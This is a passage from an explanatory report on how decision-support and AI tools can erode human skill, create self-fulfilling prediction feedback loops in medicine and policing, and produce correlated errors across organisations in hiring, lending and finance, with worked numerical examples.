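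The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori from the Polish study, suggest that any deskilling may fade after doctors stop using the software. If it does fade, a change in habit would be a better explanation than a lasting loss of ability.

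A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because doctors kept working both with and without the software. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years and matched 2,356 examinations with the software to 2,356 without. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the rest did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that some of the researchers had developed the software.

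The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) challenges this reassuring reading. In the Japanese data, doctors working without the software found more large adenomas than those using it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study did not randomise patients, so the groups may have differed. Even so, a steady adenoma detection rate does not guarantee that doctors are finding the growths that matter.

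Sánchez's October 2026 review found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. These studies show how well doctors work without the software. That is related to, but different from, how well they notice its mistakes, and none of the studies measured the catch rate.

### How many unaided cases are enough?

A simple model helps to show how much practice a reviewer might need. Let S be the reviewer's skill, with a maximum of 100, and u the number of cases they handle unaided each month. They lose a fixed share d of their skill every month and regain g points with each unaided case:

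skill lost = d × S

skill regained = g × u

A reviewer's skill holds steady when monthly gains from unaided cases equal monthly losses. This happens when u = d × S / g, where u is the number of unaided cases per month, d is the monthly rate of skill loss, S is the current skill level, and g is the skill regained per unaided case. Suppose a reviewer with a skill of 100 points loses 5% a month and regains 0.1 points per unaided case. They need 50 unaided cases a month to make up for the 5 points they lose. If they handle 200 cases a month, that is a quarter of their work.

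| Unaided cases a month | Skill after 1 year | Skill after 3 years | Level where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 86 | 75 | 70 |
| 20 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| 0 | 54 | 16 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured d or g for the tools discussed here. Real skills probably do not fall to zero, and a hard case probably teaches more than an easy one. But the model shows why a rule such as "one case in ten without the tool" may work for one reviewer and fail for another. A reviewer with 500 cases a month would get the 50 unaided cases they need, while a colleague with 100 would get only 10. Managers may also miss the decline because it is slow. A reviewer with 35 unaided cases a month still has most of their skill after a year, when the organisation may be deciding whether the tool has done harm.

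With or without a tool, reviewers get almost no practice at handling an emergency that comes up twice a year, so they have to rehearse it.

### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. America's Federal Aviation Administration similarly advises pilots to switch off the autopilot regularly and fly by hand, according to 凤凰网. Budzyń and colleagues' reply to the letters cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Bajaj and Sakran also want trainee doctors to handle cases without AI. The regulator's advice is sensible, but it does not show how much manual flying is enough, or that the same remedy works in a clinic.

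The Polish study gives reason to doubt that regular unaided work, which many people now recommend, is enough to preserve skill. Its doctors had the software off for nearly half of their examinations, and their unaided detection still seems to have fallen. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without the software, but their unaided detection did not fall. Unaided cases may therefore be insufficient without feedback. Doctors who miss an adenoma usually finish the examination without knowing it, whereas pilots who handle the controls badly feel the aircraft respond.

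Reviewers who judge each case before they see the tool's output would get practice, and also feedback, because a disagreement would prompt them to look again. But they cannot learn from the tool how to spot its errors.

Operators can practise rare cases in a simulator. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training for emergencies has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely get any real practice.

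Experts disagree about when trainees should start using AI software. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving colonoscopy software to trainees first, because only inexperienced doctors found more growths with it. An editorial described in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) warns that trainees could come to depend on the software, which would hide their weaknesses until it was removed. They differ over whether to put current patients first or those whom the trainees will treat later. A hospital could let trainees use the software only after they have reached a set standard without it, then test them unaided from time to time. No trial covered in this report has tested such a rule, and Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

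Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording performance with and without the tool separately. A hospital that reports only a combined rate may miss a decline in performance without the tool if performance with it improves. The organisation should also occasionally rehearse a day without the tool to check whether anyone still knows the manual procedure.

### When a skill can be allowed to fade

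Keeping every old skill would waste time that people could spend learning new ones. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's recollection, and some patients presumably still needed open surgery in the years between.

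Colonoscopy software may also be good enough to justify some loss of skill among the doctors who use it. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), 42 of which were chosen at random to receive the software. The adenoma detection rate at those 42 rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while the rate at 97 other hospitals fell slightly. A separate analysis of American health records, reported in GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), found that the rate of cancers diagnosed between examinations was nearly half as high with AI as under earlier practice, although other improvements in care could have contributed.

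Suppose the VA's doctors gain 4.2 points when the software is on but, like the Polish doctors, lose 6 points when it is off. If it is unavailable for 5% of examinations, they gain 3.7 points on average. It would have to be unavailable for about 41% of examinations before the loss cancelled out the gain. On these figures, a hospital with reliable equipment should accept the loss and keep a plan for outages, such as postponing non-urgent examinations.

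The calculation covers only adenomas. Serrated lesions, flatter growths that can also become cancerous, are harder to see, and the software did not improve their detection in the VA study. Budzyń and colleagues agreed with one of the letters that deskilling might be worse for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. If so, a hospital could lose a skill that the software does not replace, even if the software never breaks down.

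Jason Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the VA has since bought the AI colonoscopy software for all its hospitals (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). Dominitz and colleagues could not determine whether using the software makes doctors less skilled. To find out, the VA would now have to switch it off for some examinations.

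## Predictions that change the data they are later judged by

Once an organisation uses a tool on every case, it has no cases left to show what would have happened without the tool. Staff act on the tool's predictions, their actions change the outcomes, and the organisation then uses records of those outcomes to assess the tool or train its next version. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

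### Fulfilled, prevented or never seen

ECMO is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After five years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now puts the chance at 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital cannot find out, because no such patient receives it. The prediction is self-fulfilling, and retraining turns it into a reinforcing loop.

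Some of those patients would have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts these cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction changed how the death came about. The hospital still can't tell whether its prediction was right.

A prediction can also look wrong because people acted on it. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays out of the dangerous range, the warning looks like a false alarm. The model therefore seems less accurate when treatment works better. A hospital might then withdraw a useful model, or retrain it on records in which very sick patients appear to have been at low risk.

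In other cases, the organisation's decisions determine which outcomes it sees. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, notes that the agency ran formal investigations only for reports it had put on a high-risk track. If staff screen out a report about a child who is being harmed, no investigation will reveal the mistake. Similarly, courts cannot observe what defendants jailed before trial would have done if released.

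### Does retraining settle down?

Organisations usually respond to an outdated model by retraining it on recent data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that this fits the new model to data its predecessor produced, and that the new model then changes the data again. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this process settles.

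Let θₜ be the model after t rounds of retraining, and D(θₜ) the data that result when people act on it. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the error that a model θ makes on a case Z. Retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ) on cases from D(θₜ)

Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it charged everyone the same interest, 26% of the riskier group and 14% of the safer group would default, for an average of 20%. But the bank charges more interest to the group it predicts is riskier and less to the other. For each point between a group's predicted default rate and the average, the interest it is charged moves its actual rate a quarter of a point further from the average. The first model predicts that 26% of the riskier group will default, but 27.5% do. The retrained model predicts 27.5%, and 27.9% of the group default. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual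 rates are both 28%.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, as in this case. An optimal model is one that has the lowest error on the data it produces itself:

stable: θ has the lowest error of all models on D(θ)

optimal: θ's error on D(θ) is lower than any other model θ′'s error on D(θ′)

Finding a stable model means comparing models on fixed data, while finding an optimal one means accounting for the different data each model would produce. In the bank's case, if error means the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the optimal model predicts 32% for the riskier group and 8% for the safer one, and the actual rates are then 29% and 11%. The predictions are off by 3 percentage points, yet the average error is slightly lower than the stable model's, because a wider gap between the groups makes it easier to guess who will default. (The example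 adapts one about a biased coin in the paper.) The model is optimal only by the chosen measure of error, and the riskier borrowers default more often under it than under the stable model.

Retraining is certain to converge on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. A large γ means the error rises steeply on either side of the best model, so the best model moves less when the data change. A large β means a small change in the data can strongly alter the direction in which retraining moves the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that number is below 1. The bank's first model was 2 points from the stable one, the second half a point, and the third an eighth of a point.

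If people react too strongly to the model, retraining may never settle on a stable model. One of the paper's examples, put in hospital terms, starts with a model that predicts danger for every patient. Staff treat everyone and nobody falls ill, so the retrained model predicts no danger. Staff then treat no one and everyone falls ill, so the next retraining brings back the first model.

Even a stable model may be a poor guide to treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient with a 50% risk of blood clots if untreated and 10% if treated, whose doctor treats more intensively when the score is higher. After repeated retraining, the score could settle at 30%. Suppose that every 3 points of predicted risk prompt enough treatment to cut the real risk by 2 points. At a score of 50%, treatment lowers the risk to 17%.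 Retraining then lowers the score to 17%, doctors treat less intensively, and the risk rises to 39%. The swings get smaller until the score and the risk are both 30%. Later checks would show that the score was accurate, although patients would develop clots nearly twice as often as when doctors saw the original 50%. Milder treatment might be the right choice if the drugs have serious side effects, but here it would result from retraining rather than from anyone's decision.

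The theory also does not cover the decision whether to use a model at all. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves out the case where an organisation has no model, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one.

### When accuracy rises because patients die

A model can do harm and look more accurate as a result, even if nobody retrains it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise the hospital to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and decides to treat only patients with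 a good outlook, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

Suppose that of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and that of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy, so 20 more of them die within six months. Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with a poor forecast now die more often.

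The reverse can happen when a model directs treatment to people at high risk. Suppose that without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have a heart attack. Doctors start treating the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall to 15.

| Use of the model | Deaths or heart attacks before | After | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy only for a good outlook | 100 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
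| Heart treatment only for high risk | 50 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

A hospital that went by AUC alone would keep the first model and scrap the second.

A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would show that something had changed, because the radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But a manager might conclude that the model was out of date and retrain it to predict 20%, which would make it look well calibrated again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in the setting they studied, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has done nothing useful. Either it changed no treatment decisions, or it changed them only for patients to whom the treatment made no difference.

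Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They did not identify a real hospital where this has happened, but doctors do use forecasts this way. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, for example, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. In an earlier version of the paper, they noted that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring concentrated on predictive performance, which would not protect patients from this kind of harm.

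### Patrols and the crimes they find

Police records show which crimes officers saw or heard about, and that depends partly on where the officers were. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the consequences with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in neighbourhood A, and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in.

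If the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the final split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. One neighbourhood could end up with 90% of the patrols because officers happened to find the first few crimes there. But if an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to B.

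Reaching that outcome can take a very long time. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, and ignoring chance, B's share is only about 56% when the urn holds 2,260 balls. The number of red balls would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold for B's share to reach 90%. The result is a warning about the direction in which such a system drifts, but no police department would use one long enough to reach that outcome.

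The drift is much faster if the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur, and trained it each day on only the previous 180 days of records. As a simpler example, suppose a department starts with an even split of 1,000 monthly patrols, then divides them each month in proportion to the crimes its patrols found the month before.

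| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 20 | 141 | 859 | 14 | 95 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

Patrols in month 2 are split exactly in proportion to crime, because the patrols in month 1 were equal. From then on the records reflect both the crime rates and the patrols, and the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth every month. By month 50 the department has almost stopped patrolling A. Its results have slightly improved, from 105 crimes found a month to 110.

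Ensign and colleagues correct the data by randomly discarding some records of the crimes that patrols find, with a larger share discarded where there are more patrols. In month 20, B received 86% of the patrols, so the department drops 86% of B's 95 crimes and keeps about 13. It drops 14% of A's 14 crimes and keeps about 12. Before rounding, the ratio of B's remaining crimes to A's is 11 to 10, and the next month's patrols return to 524 in B and 476 in A. Because the department discards about three-quarters of its records, chance has more influence on the forecast. It could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Neither method helps a neighbourhood that receives no patrols, since it has no records.

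Crimes that residents report do not depend on patrols in the same way, so they weaken the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect the true rates, the paper's formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6% instead of the correct 52.4%. With the rates the paper uses for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one would get about 60% of patrols instead of 57%. These errors are modest, but they could be much larger if people in some areas are less willing to call the police.

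### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The paper built on Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), a well-known study of Oakland, California. Police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in some poor, largely non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records and found that it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. They then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to its data. Its forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places it had already targeted.

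Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests, that it did not predict drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum answered that the Oakland data included reports as well as arrests. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because the health survey offered an independent measure of it. About 65% of the incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. Lum also argued, correctly, that the simulated loop did not depend on the estimates of drug use, but it did depend on the 20% figure, which was an assumption.

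*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports field data from three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol, and each map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but no more relative to the amount of crime there.

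The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did, but it provides little evidence about the loop. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves. Because the maps alternated from day to day, both kinds of day presumably added to the same crime records, so a gradual distortion would have affected both maps equally. Each division's experiment also lasted less than eight months.

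Later work has mostly returned to simulation. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested three systems on Baltimore and found that bias grew over time in most scenarios. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. An agency that compared the systems only in their first month could therefore choose one that does worse later.

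### Notes written by one model and read by another

Language models now write part of the medical record and other models read it, so an error in a note can spread even if no doctor acts on it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, took 300 hospital admissions from a database that predates such models. They had one model add a possible diagnosis that the record did not support, and another summarise the patient's stay. The summaries repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. With a different writing model, which made shorter additions, the rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%.

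The summaries almost always described the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed, and standard quality measures did not detect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases thought that only 14 of the additions were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. This small sample suggests that an error can affect care even when the summary presents it as only a possibility.

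The same study found that adding AI-written summaries to the record made later summaries slightly worse than adding the same amount of copied human text did. The effect was about half as large as the ordinary variation between runs of the model. Human notes reworded by a model had no effect, so the damage came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

The risk is greater if developers train new models on such records. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on real radiology reports and a second only on the first one's output, and continued this way for four rounds. The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the reports they sampled. Across their experiments, the rate at which models gave reassuring reports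 despite missing a life-threatening problem tripled to 40%.

This was close to a worst case. No human-written reports entered after the first round, nobody corrected the output, and one of the two language models was GPT-2, from 2019. Real records still contain much human writing, and the researchers found that mixing in real data and filtering out poor text largely preserved the variety, while producing more synthetic text did not. But a hospital can only mix human and AI text deliberately if it can tell them apart, so it should label AI-written passages when they enter the record. He and colleagues report that 31.5% of American hospitals had already put generative AI into clinical use, so unlabelled text may be accumulating.

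### Leaving some people without a score

None of these studies followed a deployed tool through the whole loop, from its predictions through retraining to worse decisions. Researchers have observed parts of the loop, such as the concentration of arrests in Oakland and the agency that investigates only high-risk reports. The rest of the evidence comes from proofs, simulations and invented cases. Together, this is weak evidence about how often such loops do harm, but an organisation without a comparison group would not notice if it had one.

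Some tools also avoid the retraining loop because nobody retrains them. Scotland introduced version 3 of SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions, in 2012. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, the score's developers fitted it once and never updated its coefficients. Outcomes distorted by a score like this cannot affect its coefficients, but the score gets less accurate as the population and medical care change.

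Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose keeping a holdout set so that a score can be updated safely. The hospital chooses some patients at random and calculates no score for them. Their doctors treat them as they would without the tool, and the hospital trains the next version only on their records. It cannot instead use patients who had a score but received no treatment, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

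One of the paper's examples is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Suppose the score reduces cases from 3% to 2% among 20,000 pregnancies a year, which prevents 200 cases. A 5% holdout leaves 1,000 women without a score, and about 10 more of them develop the condition. The holdout is worthwhile for the population if retraining on distorted data would lose more than 5% of the score's benefit. A bigger hospital system can hold out a smaller proportion of its patients. Under the paper's assumptions, the total harm from a well-chosen holdout grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients means only about four times the harm.

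Those 10 women are still disadvantaged for the sake of others. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that a doctor who has an accurate score available is normally obliged to consider it. Patients in the holdout can have any treatment that others can, but their doctors know less about their risk. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers are rarely typical, and a score trained on them may predict poorly for other people. Choosing whole hospitals at random gives everyone in one place the same care, but makes care depend on where people live. Even with consent, a holdout may not be justified if going without the score could seriously harm someone.

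Logging what staff do after each prediction seems less drastic, and it would let an analyst tell whether a patient stayed well because the warning was wrong or because of the treatment. But Chislett and colleagues say that most British health services lack the systems to record this, and nobody can record exactly how much a score influenced a surgeon's decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which leaves the model with less data to learn from.

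Developers can also build a model that predicts what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment. In the radiotherapy example, it would show that treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and not at all for slow-growing ones. However, that hospital had always treated everyone, so its records could not show how patients fared without radiotherapy. Balcarcel and colleagues say such models ideally learn from randomised trials. With ordinary records, they depend on the assumption that the data include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome.

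Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a tool helps by giving it to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. This works whether the predictions are self-fulfilling or self-defeating, because the comparison doesn't depend on their accuracy. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may have changed. A random holdout, in which the score is withheld for some patients, can provide some of the same evidence while the tool is in use, because patients with and without a score differ only by chance.

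Outside medicine, the drawbacks of a comparison group depend on what the organisation has to do to get one. A police department could send a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen places, which would make policing somewhat less efficient. A child-protection agency that investigated random families would intrude on many people who had done nothing wrong. It could more reasonably investigate a random sample of the reports it had screened out, since someone had at least raised a concern about those children.

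## Shared models and pressure from rivals

An organisation can hold out some of its own cases and study its errors, but some risks appear only when many organisations use similar tools or compete with one another.

Errors are correlated when several decision-makers or models tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose three reviewers check the same file, and each misses 10% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of problems (10% × 10% × 10%). If they all follow the same tool and it misses 10%, the share that nobody catches can approach 10%.

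Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two reviewers:

missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of problems that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of problems will both miss 1% if ρ is 0, 5.5% if it is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every reviewer may get a hard case wrong.

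### When everyone buys the better tool

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when conditions stay the same and the shared algorithm is better than what it replaced.

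In one model, two firms hire one candidate each. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can use a list from its own evaluator or a more accurate list from an algorithm, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list.

A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Two hospitals are each hiring a surgeon, and one applicant is outstanding. Each hospital's own panel has a 50% chance of recognising her, independently of the other's. A commercial tool has a 70% chance, but if it misses her, it ranks her so low that no hospital using it hires her.

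| A hospital's chance of hiring her | Other hospital uses its own panel | Other hospital uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own panel | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Uses the tool | 52.5% | 35% |

Each hospital does better with the tool whatever the other does, so both buy it. The chance that either hires her then falls from 75%, when both used their own panels, to 70%, because a second panel sometimes recognised her when the first did not. It would be highest, at 85%, if only one hospital used the tool.

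This happens only if the tool is slightly better than the panels. If it recognised her less than 67% of the time, a hospital whose rival had the tool would do better with its own panel. Above 75%, the shared tool would beat two separate panels. The damage is also limited. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a more general version of the model, firms choosing for themselves achieve at least half of the best possible total. The proof assumes that each source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and the guarantee weakens if the sources are systematically biased.

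### Rejected everywhere

A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually try another, but that is little help if every employer uses the same screening software. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure how much such failures overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, if three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, 0.1% of applicants should be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual share is 2%, the ratio is 20.

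In one study, researchers trained several models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same population, although their accuracy was almost identical. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it. Building on the same underlying model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, systems that shared a large pretrained model had less overlap in their failures than systems trained from scratch.

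*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with real CVs. When 20 firms each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had instead picked its interviewees independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, each firm filled one post. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Shared models can therefore benefit successful applicants on average while leaving other applicants without any interviews.

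### How often models make the same mistakes

Using a different company's model from its rivals, or having one model check another, may only partly protect an organisation from these problems, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

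Models' errors can overlap more on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models contains:

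independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The difficulty of the sentences explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

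Even a very large set of models can all fail on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), though the official answers to some of those may be wrong. On a multiple-choice science test, at least one model always chose the right option. When Chen asked the same questions without the options, there were 12.7% that no model tested answered correctly. With dozens of models and a handful of options, one will often be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail together.

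Shared errors matter more if people adopt them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro then compared human forecasts on a prediction website before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear sign that they had moved towards the models' errors. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the website's users are unusually skilled. The evidence that models share mistakes is much stronger than the evidence that they have made people's mistakes more alike.

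### Selling and lending at the same time

In finance, correlated decisions can create a danger that no one could detect from a single firm's records. Suppose ten funds hold the same bonds, and each fund's decision to buy or sell moves the price by one point. On a day of bad news, six funds sell and four buy, each following its own model's recommendation, so the price falls by two points. If all ten funds follow the same model and its recommendation is to sell, the price falls by ten.

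If each fund is equally likely to buy or sell, the typical daily movement is about 3 points when they decide independently, 7 when the correlation between their decisions is 0.4, and 10 when they always agree. A large fall can raise every model's estimate of the bonds' risk, which may lead to more recommendations to sell. This reinforcing loop can occur even if each recommendation is sensible for the fund that receives it.

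Lending can contract in a similar way. Suppose a small company needs to replace a loan that is about to expire, and each of five banks has a 40% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is about 1% if the banks judge independently, but 40% if they use the same credit model. A company that cannot replace its loan may default, which makes the model's pessimistic forecast look justified.

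Financial firms have failed together without AI. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' increasingly similar methods of assessing credit "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". Relying on one supplier carries a related risk. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) recounts how a single update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

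In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, named market correlations as one of AI's possible dangers, along with cyber risks, poor control of models and dependence on outside suppliers. The FSB's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) surveyed how authorities track these dangers. It concluded that monitoring was "still at an early stage", according to Investment Executive's *As AI takes off regulators struggle to keep up*. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that market correlations and dependence on suppliers were among the hardest to monitor, because regulators have little data and firms disclose too little.

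The FSB's warnings concern what could happen and are not evidence that similar AI models have already caused a sell-off. Such evidence would be hard to collect because well-informed people also sell at the same time when the news is bad. A regulator would need to know which models each firm used and what advice it received to separate the two causes.

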